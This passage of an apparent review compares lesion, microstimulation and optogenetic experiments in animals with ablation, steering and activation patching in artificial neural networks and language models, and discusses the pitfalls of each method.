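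In an artificial network, the later layers still need a number to calculate with, so the experimenter has to put something in place of the missing activation. If a(x) is a part's activation for input x, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists three common replacements:

- **Zero ablation:** 0.
- **Mean ablation:** the average of a(x) over many inputs.
- **Resample ablation:** a(x′), where x′ is another input chosen at random.

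Suppose a unit's activation is 4 for singular nouns and 6 for plural ones, and both are equally common. Replacing the activation with zero puts it far outside the normal range, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that such a value can act as a strong signal to later parts. The mean, 5, is a reasonable guess for an unknown value, but this unit never produces it. Resampling gives a normal value, but half the time that value is the original one, and otherwise it gives later layers wrong information instead of none.

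The choice of replacement value can change the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that kept only the parts thought to produce a model's prediction and replaced all the others. The model still made the prediction in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and in 3 per cent with resampled values. The rate was higher with zeros partly because they also removed parts that normally oppose the prediction. In other cases, zeros can be more disruptive than the alternative. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that models had to keep more parts to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. A result is more reliable if it holds under several replacements, and if removing the same number of random parts does less harm, as it did in the tests of language-selective units.

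### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, damage to one part impairs task A but not task B. This might mean that the part is specific to A, or that A is harder and so any damage impairs it first. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to a second part impairs B but not A.

The patient H.M. lost the inner parts of both temporal lobes in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. Afterwards he could still repeat a short series of digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described the reverse pattern in K.F., who had damage to the left side of his brain. He could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet he learned lists of words normally. A difference in difficulty between the two kinds of task cannot explain both patterns, because both patients should then have had more trouble with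 the harder kind. Many psychologists concluded that short-term and long-term memory are separate systems.

A double dissociation can also arise when both parts contribute to both tasks. Suppose parts a and b each work at a level between 0 and 1. Task A succeeds if 2a + b is at least 2, and task B succeeds if a + 2b is at least 2. If both parts start at 1, destroying part a leaves a total of 1 for task A and 2 for task B, so only task A fails. Destroying part b makes only task B fail. But part b still contributes to task A. If part a is working at 0.6, the total for task A is 2.2 with part b intact and 1.2 without it, so task A succeeds only with part b.

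In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (2016), Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues argue that strictly establishing what each region contributes would require testing every combination of intact and damaged regions. Removing each part one at a time is not enough, as the lesioned microprocessor showed.

### How a second lesion changes the result

Removing a part that matters may cause no lasting deficit, because another part can do the same job. In primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, permanently removing either area disrupts rapid eye movements only temporarily, but removing both causes a lasting disruption. In mice, a planned movement similarly recovered unless experimenters silenced the motor cortex in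 both hemispheres.

A second lesion can also partly undo the harm of the first. In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats with damage to the visual cortex on one side ignored objects on the opposite side of their visual field. Damaging the superior colliculus in the other hemisphere partly restored their responses, a result now called the Sprague effect. One explanation is that the two sides compete. The cortical damage weakens one side, the intact colliculus on the other side suppresses it, and the second lesion removes that suppression. A researcher who had seen only the effect of the first lesion would have concluded that the cats could not respond without the damaged cortex.

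### Sudden silencing

The zebra finch result that Hu and colleagues cite comes from *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, in which Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared temporary silencing with permanent damage in two species. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after permanent lesions of the motor cortex. But when Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced the motor cortex of five trained rats with muscimol, performance dropped sharply, even though the drug affected a much smaller volume than the lesions had. They later destroyed the motor cortex of the rat that had received the weakest dose, and ten days afterwards it performed as well as before.

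In finches, an area called HVC controls the timing of song, and another area, Nif, excites it. Injecting muscimol into Nif reduced adult song to something like the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. But five birds with permanent Nif lesions sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

To find out what had changed in those two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side. In the four birds that lost most of Nif on that side, HVC's activity during song changed abruptly, then returned to its earlier pattern over the next few days. The pattern recovered mainly overnight, when the birds were not singing, so practice is unlikely to explain the recovery. In a simulation, neurons that became easier to excite after losing their input produced a similar recovery.

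Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" if suddenly silencing it makes a behaviour fail even though the area provides no information the behaviour needs, and "instructive" if it does provide such information. By this test, Nif is permissive for adult song, though young birds need it to learn their songs by imitation. How an area is silenced also matters. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200 milliseconds of light aimed at Nif's connections to HVC left the song of four birds unchanged.

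Ablating part of a language model is closer to sudden silencing than to a permanent lesion. Its weights stay fixed unless the researcher retrains the model, so later layers can't gradually adapt to the loss as HVC did. They can still compensate immediately, because their activations depend on what earlier layers produce.

### Self-repair in language models

GPT-2 Small can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. In the intact model, the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) is 2.57 higher for "Mary" than for "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the name movers and these backups together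 does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

A backup head may have no effect when a researcher removes it from the intact model, which makes it look irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

Ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave a figure of about 40 per cent, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. The method works only if the researcher already knows the main heads.

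McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had found similar compensation after removing whole attention layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

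If an attention head adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the remaining 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some self-repair occurs because a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size before making a prediction. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges the other parts' contributions. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2 per cent. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect,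 though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They recommend holding the scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the scale most.

They also found neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that cancellation of this kind is the explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true and found that one or two neurons in each carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of removing the signal in these neurons, they set it to different strengths, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal activation, at −1 the activation for a matching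 statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 the midpoint. They then measured how much each later part supported the correct answer, and fitted a line:

E(λ) = c + gλ

Suppose c = 0 and g = −2. The part lowers the correct answer's score by 2 in the intact model, has no effect at λ = 0 and raises the score by 2 at λ = −1. After an ordinary ablation, the part would look like a backup that had switched on, although it had only stopped lowering the score. A true backup would stay inactive until the signal had weakened enough, and then start to contribute.

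Of the 81 later parts Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted effects at intermediate strengths fairly well. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is the release of existing opposition. However, they had selected parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the models.

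Real backups may exist as well. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Opposition from other heads almost disappeared, while backup heads contributed more. Blocking only the direct input from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so it must depend on other routes through the model.

Whatever the mechanism, the size of the loss from removing a head is a poor measure of its importance. Rushing and Nanda think this is less serious for researchers who only need to separate important parts from unimportant ones, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. Borderline parts may still be misclassified.

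### Shapley values

Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis tries to deal with redundancy by lesioning many combinations of parts. It borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine starting with every part removed and restoring the parts one at a time. The value of part i is the average improvement when it returns, over all possible orders:

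γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here n is the number of parts, R is one of the n! possible orders of restoring them, S_R is the set of parts restored before i in that order, and v is performance when only the listed parts are intact. The parts' values add up to the intact system's performance if performance is zero when every part is removed.

Suppose either of two interchangeable units is enough for a performance of 1. Removing one unit alone causes no loss, so a researcher who tests only single lesions could conclude that neither unit matters. If the researcher removes both units and then restores them one at a time, the first raises performance from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half of the possible orders, so its average contribution, called its Shapley value, is one half.

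Two units that are both essential also have a value of one half each, because whichever is added second provides the whole improvement. The Shapley value alone can't distinguish these cases, but the interaction can, which is the value of the two units together minus the value of each when the other is missing.

| | Either unit is enough | Both units are essential |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after removing one unit | 0 | 1 |
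| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so researchers usually test some and estimate the others. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) reanalysed experiments that had used a laser to kill pairs of sensory neurons in *C. elegans*. Eight pairs give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The experiments covered 31, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict the rest. One pair, ASE, was the most important for moving towards all four chemicals they analysed. Another, ASH, had a negative value, so on average the worms did better without it. This fits separate evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxins.

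### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single and combined lesions in a network small enough to examine in detail. The network played Space Invaders, an arcade game where the player shoots descending aliens and dodges their fire. An evolutionary algorithm had produced it by repeatedly altering candidate networks and keeping the best players. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections, with 12 inputs that summarised two frames of the game and six outputs for the possible actions. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Its score fell to 175 when it received noise instead of the game and to 129 when its connection weights were shuffled, so it had learned something about the game.

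Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed each neuron in turn. Two input neurons, numbered −1 and −9, seemed the most important, while removing neuron 0 made little difference. They then cut each connection in turn. The most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, even though removing the whole neuron had also removed that connection.

The Shapley analysis used 1,000 random orders and tested about 70,000 combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, mainly because of its connection to itself. The connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative Shapley value, although cutting it alone had little effect.

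The network's wiring explains these results. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input from neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting this self-connection lets neuron 0 dominate the other outputs, so the player stands still and gets shot. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well restores normal play, which is a Sprague effect in a network with fixed weights. Removing neuron 0 also prevents the player from getting stuck in "no action".

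Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased ranking. They are clearly right about the connections, since no single lesion could have revealed how the two interact. Their case is weaker for neuron 0, because the intact network can do without it. Its high Shapley value is an average over many damaged networks, most of which would never occur in normal play. A researcher who wants to know what the working network depends on may care more about the single-lesion result. Fakhar and Hilgetag also stress that Shapley values do not reveal mechanisms, and they had to examine the neurons' activity and connections to find the mechanism in this case.

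Recording the activity would not have exposed the problem with the single-lesion ranking, because the two kinds of evidence seemed to agree. The single lesions that most changed the correlations between neurons also tended to lower the score most. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) calculated Shapley values at each moment in a network that predicted a chaotic signal. One neuron's activity barely fluctuated, but the neuron contributed a lot to the output because later operations amplified its activity.

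### Testing lesion mapping on simulated deficits

Researchers can't choose which areas a stroke damages, so they have to compare patients whose damage happens to differ. Areas supplied by the same artery are often damaged together, which can make it hard to separate their effects. Suppose a deficit occurs in every patient with damage to area A and in no one else. Of 100 patients, 50 have damage to A, and 40 of these also have damage to area B, compared with five of the other 50. The deficit then occurs in 40 of the 45 patients with damage to B (89 per cent) and 10 of the 55 without it (18 per cent), so B seems important even though damage to it doesn't cause the deficit.

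In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) took real lesion maps from 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and invented a function that depended on one or two of them. They gave each patient a score based on the damage to those areas, then tested how often four lesion inference methods recovered the right areas.

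Two of the methods analyse each area separately. Lesion-symptom mapping compares the scores of patients with and without damage to an area, and lesion-symptom correlation relates the amount of damage to the score. The other two analyse all the areas together. One trains a model to predict the scores and measures how much worse its predictions get without each area. The other estimates Shapley values, using a trained model to predict scores for combinations of damaged areas that are missing from the data.

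When one area determined whether a patient had a deficit, lesion-symptom mapping always identified that area, but it also implicated 53 per cent of the uninvolved areas, or about 21 of 40. It classified only 48 per cent of all areas correctly, though correcting for total lesion size raised its accuracy to 71 per cent. Lesion-symptom correlation classified 33 per cent correctly. The two methods that considered all areas together classified every area correctly.

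The advantage shrank when two areas contributed in proportion to how much of each was intact:

| How performance depends on the two areas | Lesion-symptom mapping | Prediction model | Shapley analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the intact fractions | 33% | 53% | 59% |
| Average of the intact fractions | 33% | 52% | 64% |
| Best when both areas are equally intact | 45% | 79% | 94% |

These percentages count even a tiny contribution from an uninvolved area as an error. On a measure that accounts for the size of the errors, the prediction model and Shapley analysis still did much better than lesion-symptom mapping. But Shapley analysis classified only 33 per cent of areas correctly, against 29 per cent for lesion-symptom mapping, when performance was the average of one pair of areas that may be involved in spatial neglect, a disorder in which patients ignore one side of space.

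Real patients would probably be harder still. Zavaglia and colleagues tried two or three ways of preparing the training data for the prediction model and the Shapley analysis, and kept the most accurate results. A researcher studying real patients could not choose this way, because the paper's measure of accuracy requires knowing the true areas. Noise also raised the error score for Shapley analysis, from 12 to 53 per cent in one simulation where only half of the patients with damage to both relevant areas had a deficit.

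## What does changing or swapping activity show?

A lesion can show that a system needs a part, but many kinds of damage make performance worse. Setting a part's activity to a chosen value allows a more specific test, because a hypothesis about what the activity represents also predicts how behaviour should change. For example, if certain neurons represent upward motion, silencing them should make an animal worse at judging motion, but that could happen for many other reasons. Stimulating them should make the animal report upward motion more often, which few other hypotheses would predict.

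### Microstimulation of motion-sensitive cortex

More than 90 per cent of neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey brain prefer one direction of motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes both lesions and stimulation of MT. The day after a neurotoxin was injected into a small part of MT, a monkey needed a motion signal three to eight times as strong as before to judge the direction of motion, although it could still judge the orientation of a stationary pattern normally. But the lesion could have had this effect even if MT only supplied general excitation to another area that carried the important signals.

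Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested this in 1990 with microstimulation, a weak current that activates neurons near an electrode's tip. Neighbouring MT neurons respond most to similar directions of motion, so the current could activate mainly neurons that prefer one direction. The monkeys watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random. They looked at one of two lights to report whether the shared motion was in the neurons' preferred direction or the opposite one. On a random half of trials, the experimenters applied 10 microamps at 200 pulses per second while the dots were visible.

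They expressed the effect in units of the stimulus. Let c be the percentage of dots moving together, with positive values for the preferred direction, and let f(c) be the proportion of preferred choices without stimulation. With stimulation, the proportion is approximately

f(c + s)

where s is the shift. At one site s was 7.7 and at another it was 20.1. At the second site, the monkey therefore judged completely random dots roughly as if 20 per cent of them were moving in the preferred direction. Stimulation had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it favoured the preferred direction.

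At two sites only 250 micrometres apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, stimulation biased the choices in opposite directions. The effect mostly disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field to which the neurons responded. General excitation would not produce such a specific bias. Stimulation is also unlikely to have biased the choices by favouring a particular eye movement, because the positions of the lights varied widely between sites.

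Response times also suggest how later areas use the signal. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys respond whenever they were ready. Stimulation sped up choices of the preferred direction and slowed choices of the opposite one, so it affected response times even when it did not determine the choice. This fits a process that compares evidence for the two directions and accumulates it to a threshold. Hu and colleagues recommend predictions of this kind, which specify when an effect should appear and what else should change.

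### Reactivating a memory

The cells active during one experience are scattered among others, so an electrode can't stimulate only those cells. Optogenetics can, by making chosen neurons produce a protein that activates them in response to light. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Liu, Ramirez and colleagues used mice in which recently active neurons produced this protein only when the mice's food did not contain the drug doxycycline. They targeted the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2 to 4 per cent of the main cells are active in a given place.

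The mice first got used to a safe box, A. The experimenters then withdrew the drug and gave the mice electric shocks in a different box, B, so that cells active during the shocks became sensitive to light. After restoring the drug, they returned the mice to box A and switched a light in the brain on and off. The mice froze, a sign of fear, about 15 per cent of the time with the light on and much less with it off. Shortening the drug-free period from two days to one, which labelled fewer unrelated cells, raised freezing to about 25 per cent. Stimulating both sides of the brain raised it to about 35 per cent. Mice typically freeze about 60 per cent of the time when they return to the place where they were shocked.

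The controls make it unlikely that light or extra activity alone caused the freezing. Light had no such effect in mice that had received no shocks, or in mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. It also did not cause freezing when the labelled cells had been active in a harmless third box and the mice had received shocks in box B.

In *Implanting false memories*, Ramirez describes a 2013 experiment that used the same technique to create a new association. The experimenters labelled cells that were active in a harmless box, then reactivated them while the mice received shocks elsewhere. The mice later froze in the harmless box, where they had never been shocked, but not in another box. The same procedure failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. About 30 per cent of active cells overlapped between two boxes in CA1, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate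 gyrus. This overlap may explain the failure, but so may the stimulation settings, which were the same in both areas. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* cites later evidence that memory cells in CA1 respond better to 4 light pulses per second than to the 20 used in the original dentate gyrus experiment. A failed activation is therefore weak evidence that a part of the brain doesn't carry a memory.

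Liu and colleagues stress that activating these cells was sufficient for recall but might not be necessary, because CA1 also receives input that bypasses the dentate gyrus. Colón, Famuyide and Eisch (2026), in *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, require evidence of both sufficiency and necessity before they call a group of cells an engram, the physical trace of a memory. In one experiment they review, inhibiting such cells during recall reduced fear. In other cases, light restored memories that mice no longer showed on their own, such as memories from infancy. The cells could evidently produce the behaviour even though normal cues no longer triggered it.

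### Stimulating chosen neurons

Holographic stimulation splits a laser beam so that it hits many selected neurons at once, while a second laser records activity nearby. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick when they saw moving stripes at one angle and not to lick for stripes at right angles to those. They identified a group of about 14 neurons in each mouse's visual cortex that tended to fire together for the "lick" stripes. Stimulating 6 to 13 neurons outside this group while those stripes were visible lowered the mice's score (the rate of correct licks minus the rate of wrong ones) from 81.5 to 66.8 per cent.

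Stimulating as few as two well-connected members of the group reactivated the rest and improved performance on faint stripes. It could also trigger licking when no stripes were shown, if it reactivated the group. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues describe such groups as apparently necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but their evidence is much stronger for sufficiency than for necessity. During the disruptive stimulation, the "lick" stripes activated the group reliably in only 4.3 per cent of presentations, down from 88 per cent, yet the mice still responded correctly most of the time. Other neurons, perhaps outside the small area they recorded, must have carried enough information for the task.

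In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), Marshel, Kim and colleagues used light to stimulate groups of about 30 neurons that respond most to either vertical or horizontal stripes. According to Stanford, with no stripes shown, trained mice licked in response to the "vertical" pattern of light but not the "horizontal" one. Both patterns activate visual cortex, so the mice can't have been responding merely to being stimulated.

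Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, rewarded mice for licking when a laser activated arbitrary neurons in an area that processes touch from the whiskers. The mice learned to detect about 14 active neurons, and their performance levelled off at about 37. These neurons had no shared meaning for the task before training, so an animal's ability to use artificial activity does not show what that activity normally represents.

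### Steering a network

Steering is the closest equivalent of microstimulation in an artificial network. The researcher adds a vector v to an activation h as the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers can change a model's activation by adding αv, where v is a vector and the number α sets the strength. One way to obtain v is to subtract the average activation for one kind of text from the average for another. If the averages are (3, 1) for happy texts and (1, 2) for sad texts, then v = (2, −1). With α = 0.5, a new activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). If the model then writes more cheerfully, and random vectors of the same length have no such effect, the direction can influence mood in the model's text. The model may still normally use a different direction.

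Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, used an AI research system to find attention heads that help language models distinguish facts from people's beliefs. If a model reads that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, it may wrongly answer Los Angeles when asked where the final really is. In the small model Pythia-1B, removing one head lowered accuracy on questions about James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34. Removing a different set of heads lowered accuracy on questions about the fact from 0.78 to 0.21, but raised accuracy on questions about the belief to 1.00.

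The system then used a probe to identify the kind of question and amplified the matching heads, which made answers more accurate and consistent. The rise to 1.00 suggests that heads helpful for one kind of question interfere with the other, which would explain why the system needed the probe.

Control over behaviour is also a poor measure of understanding. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, asking the model for the desired content worked better than any of the steering methods tested, even though it requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

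### Activation patching

Steering requires choosing a vector and a strength. Activation patching takes the new value from the network's own response to another input. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model carries the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and store its activations.
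2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", adjusted so that both prompts have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one from the same place in the clean run. Let the model recompute everything that follows.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.

A common measure is the logit difference, here the raw score for "Paris" minus the raw score for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 for the clean prompt, −2 for the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after the patch. Then

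recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for many layers and token positions. The scores need not add up to 1, because the same information can pass through several layers in turn, and patching any one of them may restore it.

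Cirillo and colleagues studied a network that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. They ran it on the sound of rain but replaced the output of the MLP in its first block with the output recorded for the sound of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. The same happened when they replaced the MLP output in either of the next two blocks. These early MLPs therefore pass on information that separates the two sounds. They need not be where the network recognises a vacuum cleaner, since swapping the input sound itself would also change the answer.

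Each patch requires another run of the model, which is slow for thousands of parts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient, or how much the output measure M would change with a tiny change in each activation. For an activation a,

estimated change in M = gradient · (new a − old a)

If the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the activation would change by (2, −1), the estimate is 1 + 1 = 2. The method assumes that M changes at a constant rate, so its estimate can be badly wrong for large swaps.

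### Which way to patch

Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. The results can be opposite. Suppose two attention heads both carry the name of the landmark:

| Patch one head only | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
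| Clean activation into corrupted run | Full recovery | No recovery |
| Corrupted activation into clean run | No loss | Full loss |

A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss the heads in one of these cases. "Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because patching cannot reveal parts that the task requires but that behave the same way for both prompts. For example, both prompts contain "is in the city of", so whatever the model does with those words happens in both runs.

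### The choice of corruption and metric

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda showed that patching can identify different parts of the same model depending on how researchers corrupt the prompt and score the result. One common corruption adds random noise to the model's encoding of the subject's name, and another replaces the name with a different one. Zhang and Nanda generally prefer replacement because noise can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

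They also prefer logit differences to probabilities. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers in the example above. The probability of "Paris" is then 0.98 in the clean run, 0.12 in the corrupted run and 0.92 after the patch. The recovery is (0.92 − 0.12) / (0.98 − 0.12), or about 0.93, compared with 0.75 by logit difference. Probability can also hide parts that oppose the right answer. If another patch lowered the logit difference from −2 to −4, the recovery would be −0.33 by logits but only −0.12 by probability, because the probability of "Paris" was already close to zero.

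### Activity outside the normal range

Electrical and optical stimulation can produce activity that would not occur naturally. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation, says that researchers combine the current with a real visual stimulus partly to make the activity more natural. *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* cites evidence that a neuron may respond to light 5 to 15 micrometres to the side of its cell body, or 20 to 50 micrometres above or below it, so light aimed at one cell may activate another. Stimulation also changes the surrounding network. Dalgleish and colleagues found that activating more neurons suppressed more of their neighbours.

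One check is to compare the evoked activity with natural activity. When Marshel and colleagues did this, they excluded any neuron that they had ever stimulated or that was close to a target. This precaution removed nearly half of the recorded neurons. The rest responded to stimulation much as they did to real stripes. Similarly, *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* reports that a decoder trained only on visual responses could classify activity evoked by stimulation alone.

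Swapping a normal value into a network can still produce abnormal activity. Suppose two units, a and b, always have the same value, either 1 or −1. Patching only b can produce the pair (1, −1), which no input would produce. A later unit that computes max(0, a − b − 1) outputs 0 for both natural pairs but 1 for the artificial one. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Satchel Grant and colleagues found that common interventions often move activity outside its natural range. Some of these changes are harmless because they do not affect later layers, but others can activate pathways that are normally inactive.

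### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers often want to swap one feature and leave the rest of an activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, they can replace only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched = old + (v · (new − old)) v

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that this can create an illusion. Suppose a model has two units that are not part of its real mechanism. The first is 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for another, but no later part of the model uses it. Changing the second would strongly affect the output, but it is 0 for every prompt. The activations for the two kinds of prompt are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and patching either unit separately does not change the output.

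Patching along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from the first prompt into the second changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The difference in the irrelevant first unit has activated the dormant second unit, which changes the output. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that v carries the feature. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in language models, and proposed removing the part of v that doesn't affect later layers and patching again. In this example, only the second unit remains, and the effect disappears.

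Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. Their objection to the definition is persuasive, because a direction that carries a real feature may well have some part that later layers ignore. But the practical risk remains, and the more freely a researcher can search for a direction that changes the output, the more important it is to check that the patched activity resembles activity the model produces by itself.

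### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues reasoned that if patching reveals where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change it. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, restored one activation at a time, and found that MLPs in the middle layers had a large effect at the subject's last token. They then changed individual facts by editing the weights of an MLP in that range.

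In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether patching results show which layer to edit to change a fact. They could change facts by editing layers other than those where patching suggested the facts were stored. The patching results gave essentially no guidance about which layer was best for overwriting a fact. In one variant of the editing task, patching results did relate to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

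Patching tests whether an existing activation can restore the old answer, whereas editing only requires a place where new weights can produce a new answer. Makelov and colleagues suggest that some edits may work through the kind of dormant direction that makes subspace patching results misleading. The success or failure of an edit therefore doesn't show whether the model stored the fact at the edited location.

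Localisation may still help if it identifies what a part does as well as its effect on the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues compared edits to parts chosen by their effect on the output with edits to parts that seemed to look up the facts. Edits to the lookup parts remained more effective when the questions changed format, and they were harder to reverse by further training.

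## Which connections carry the computation?

Patching can show that activity in one part of a network affects the output, but the effect may travel by many routes. To describe a circuit, researchers also need to know which parts act on which others. They first have to find the connections in a brain, whereas those in an artificial network are already known and the difficulty is picking out the few that matter for a given behaviour.

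### Mapping a brain's wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses where they pass signals to each other. To make one, researchers cut preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. The map shows which neurons connect, where, and at how many synapses. It does not show how strong each synapse is or how a neuron turns its input into spikes. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that can spread beyond a synapse and change how a whole circuit responds.

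John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but it did not by itself explain the animal's behaviour. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues tested how well the diagram predicts the flow of signals. They activated neurons with light while recording from the others, and measured 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference comes from signals that neurons send outside synapses, which wiring diagrams do not include.

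The adult fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, a 2023 preprint that *Nature* published in 2024, maps about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. One program detected the synapses in the images. Another predicted which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and researchers use these predictions to infer whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets.

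The largest map of this kind in the mouse covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The MICrONS consortium published it in 2025. Before preparing the tissue, the researchers recorded roughly 75,000 neurons in the same mouse as it watched videos, so they could compare wiring with responses. Neurons that respond to similar visual features connect more often than their closeness alone would explain, but what the cortex computes with this wiring is still unknown.

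### Simulations built from fly wiring

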